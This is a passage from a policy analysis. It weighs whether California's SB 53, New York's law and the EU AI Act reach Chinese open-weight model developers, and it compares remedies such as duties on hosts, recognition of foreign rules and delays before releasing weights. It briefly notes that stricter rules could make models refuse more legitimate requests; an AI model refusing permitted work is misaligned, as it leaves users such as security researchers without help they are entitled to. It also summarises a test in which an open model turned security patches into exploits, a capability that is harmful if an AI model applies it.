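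A transparency duty would help here, since SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and say what part outside evaluators played. But the revenue threshold would exclude Z.ai, the company whose models most need that disclosure. CAISI gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue as $105 million. Even if that quadrupled in 2026, it would still be below the $500 million threshold going into 2027. Z.ai would then not have to produce a risk framework or face civil penalties in California or New York, however much computing it used to train GLM.

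### Do these laws push users towards Chinese models?

Critics argue that the laws burden the companies regulators can reach, while customers move to models from companies regulators can't reach. Customers are moving to such models. House investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Much of this use is hard to track, because a company can modify a model, rename it and build it into another product.

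These customers give reasons that have little to do with safety law. The House committees found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption. Zhang reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 percent by moving to DeepSeek-V3, and that Lindy, which sells AI assistants, saved about 95 percent by replacing Claude with V4. European companies also worry about losing access to American models. In June 2026, US export controls briefly took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can't lose access this way.

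Compliance costs are small compared with existing price differences. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. If safety paperwork added one percent to Anthropic's price, which is probably a high estimate, the task would cost about 12 cents more. Few customers would switch over 12 cents when they could already save more than $12. The price gap is narrower for K3.1 Pro, which costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but the gap with Opus is still much larger than any plausible reporting cost.

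The critics have a better argument against rules that are stricter than SB 53. If a law made American companies delay their models or refuse more requests, a security researcher doing legitimate work might well switch to GLM. Strict rules could also hurt American developers of open-weight models, who compete most directly with the Chinese ones. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier and three months behind K3.1 Pro. The House committees conclude that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

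Supporters reply that complying costs little and that severe risks appear first at the leading laboratories, which the laws do reach. The capability gap supports the claim that dangerous abilities appear there first. But Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview, whereas Z.ai published GLM-5.3 for everyone. Criminals may therefore first get unrestricted use of a given ability through a model from Beijing, even if a San Francisco laboratory developed it first. This makes American laboratories' disclosures more valuable, because defenders can also learn from an honest report on a closed model what open models will probably be able to do within a few months.

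It is harder to say how much harm would follow. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 reached a similar level and little seemed to change in the month after its release. By 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws, he still largely held this view but said he was nervous about it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Lambert is right that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, but a month or two is too short to tell whether criminals will learn to use these models for the other steps.

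Supporters' last claim, that access to rich markets gives regulators leverage, is true mainly of paid services. DeepSeek changed its app to return to South Korea's app stores, but most Chinese developers had not published the training-data summaries the EU requires when enforcement began. Regulators' leverage may grow as these companies look for revenue. According to the House committees, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A developer that wants such an agreement with a European bank will probably have to answer the bank's questions about safety.

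On balance, the argument about driving users away is weak against the transparency duties in the two state laws, but it gets stronger as the rules get stricter. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk is somewhere in between, because it would do more for safety than a published report but could also make a compliant model less useful.

### Would other remedies work better?

Lawmakers could put duties on the companies that host or sell access to these models. This would require almost nothing from China except better documentation, which would make the duties easier to meet. An American cloud company that runs K3 can monitor requests and block users, which Moonshot can't do for copies run by others. K3 is so large that most people will use a hosted copy, so these duties would cover a large share of ordinary use. They wouldn't stop an attacker who rents bare chips and loads the weights privately.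 California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made cloud companies identify some of their customers. That could help with this problem, but it would also burden many harmless customers.

A narrower rule could require businesses to record which models they use. The House committees group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". A record would help a hospital or power company find and replace a model after testers discover a serious fault, though it wouldn't make the model itself safer. Repositories could also be asked to label the origin of modified models, but they can't track private copies. Alibaba's ModelScope would take part only if Alibaba or Beijing agreed.

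Recognising equivalent foreign rules would require more of China. SB 53 already lets California's emergency services office accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the two are similar. The legislature could extend this to foreign standards, so that a Chinese developer could satisfy California with a report it had already filed at home. But China would first need comparable rules on catastrophic risk. It already requires security assessments for many public chatbots, but these deal largely with illegal and politically sensitive content. Beijing's proposed export controls come closer because they specifically cover AI that writes malicious code, but they would give open-source releases near-automatic approval. For California to be able to check the process, China would also have to let developers share their assessments with foreign regulators, which its Data Security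 Law restricts.

An international agreement could reach every developer at once. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China belongs to the G20 and signed the declaration at Britain's first AI safety summit in 2023, but that declaration imposed no duties. To make open-weight models safer, a compact would need China to require testing before release and to let someone outside the company see the results.

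The most useful term might be a minimum delay between opening an API and publishing the weights. Moonshot already waits about 11 or 12 days, and the British and American institutes took only a week to produce a preliminary assessment of K3. They published it in time, but Moonshot had no obligation to wait for it or act on it. A former State Department official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI also tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week, but the results then stayed inside the government for months. The United States and nine other governments already share testing methods, so they could do much of this work without China, but only Beijing could make a Chinese laboratory hold back the weights if the tests went badly.
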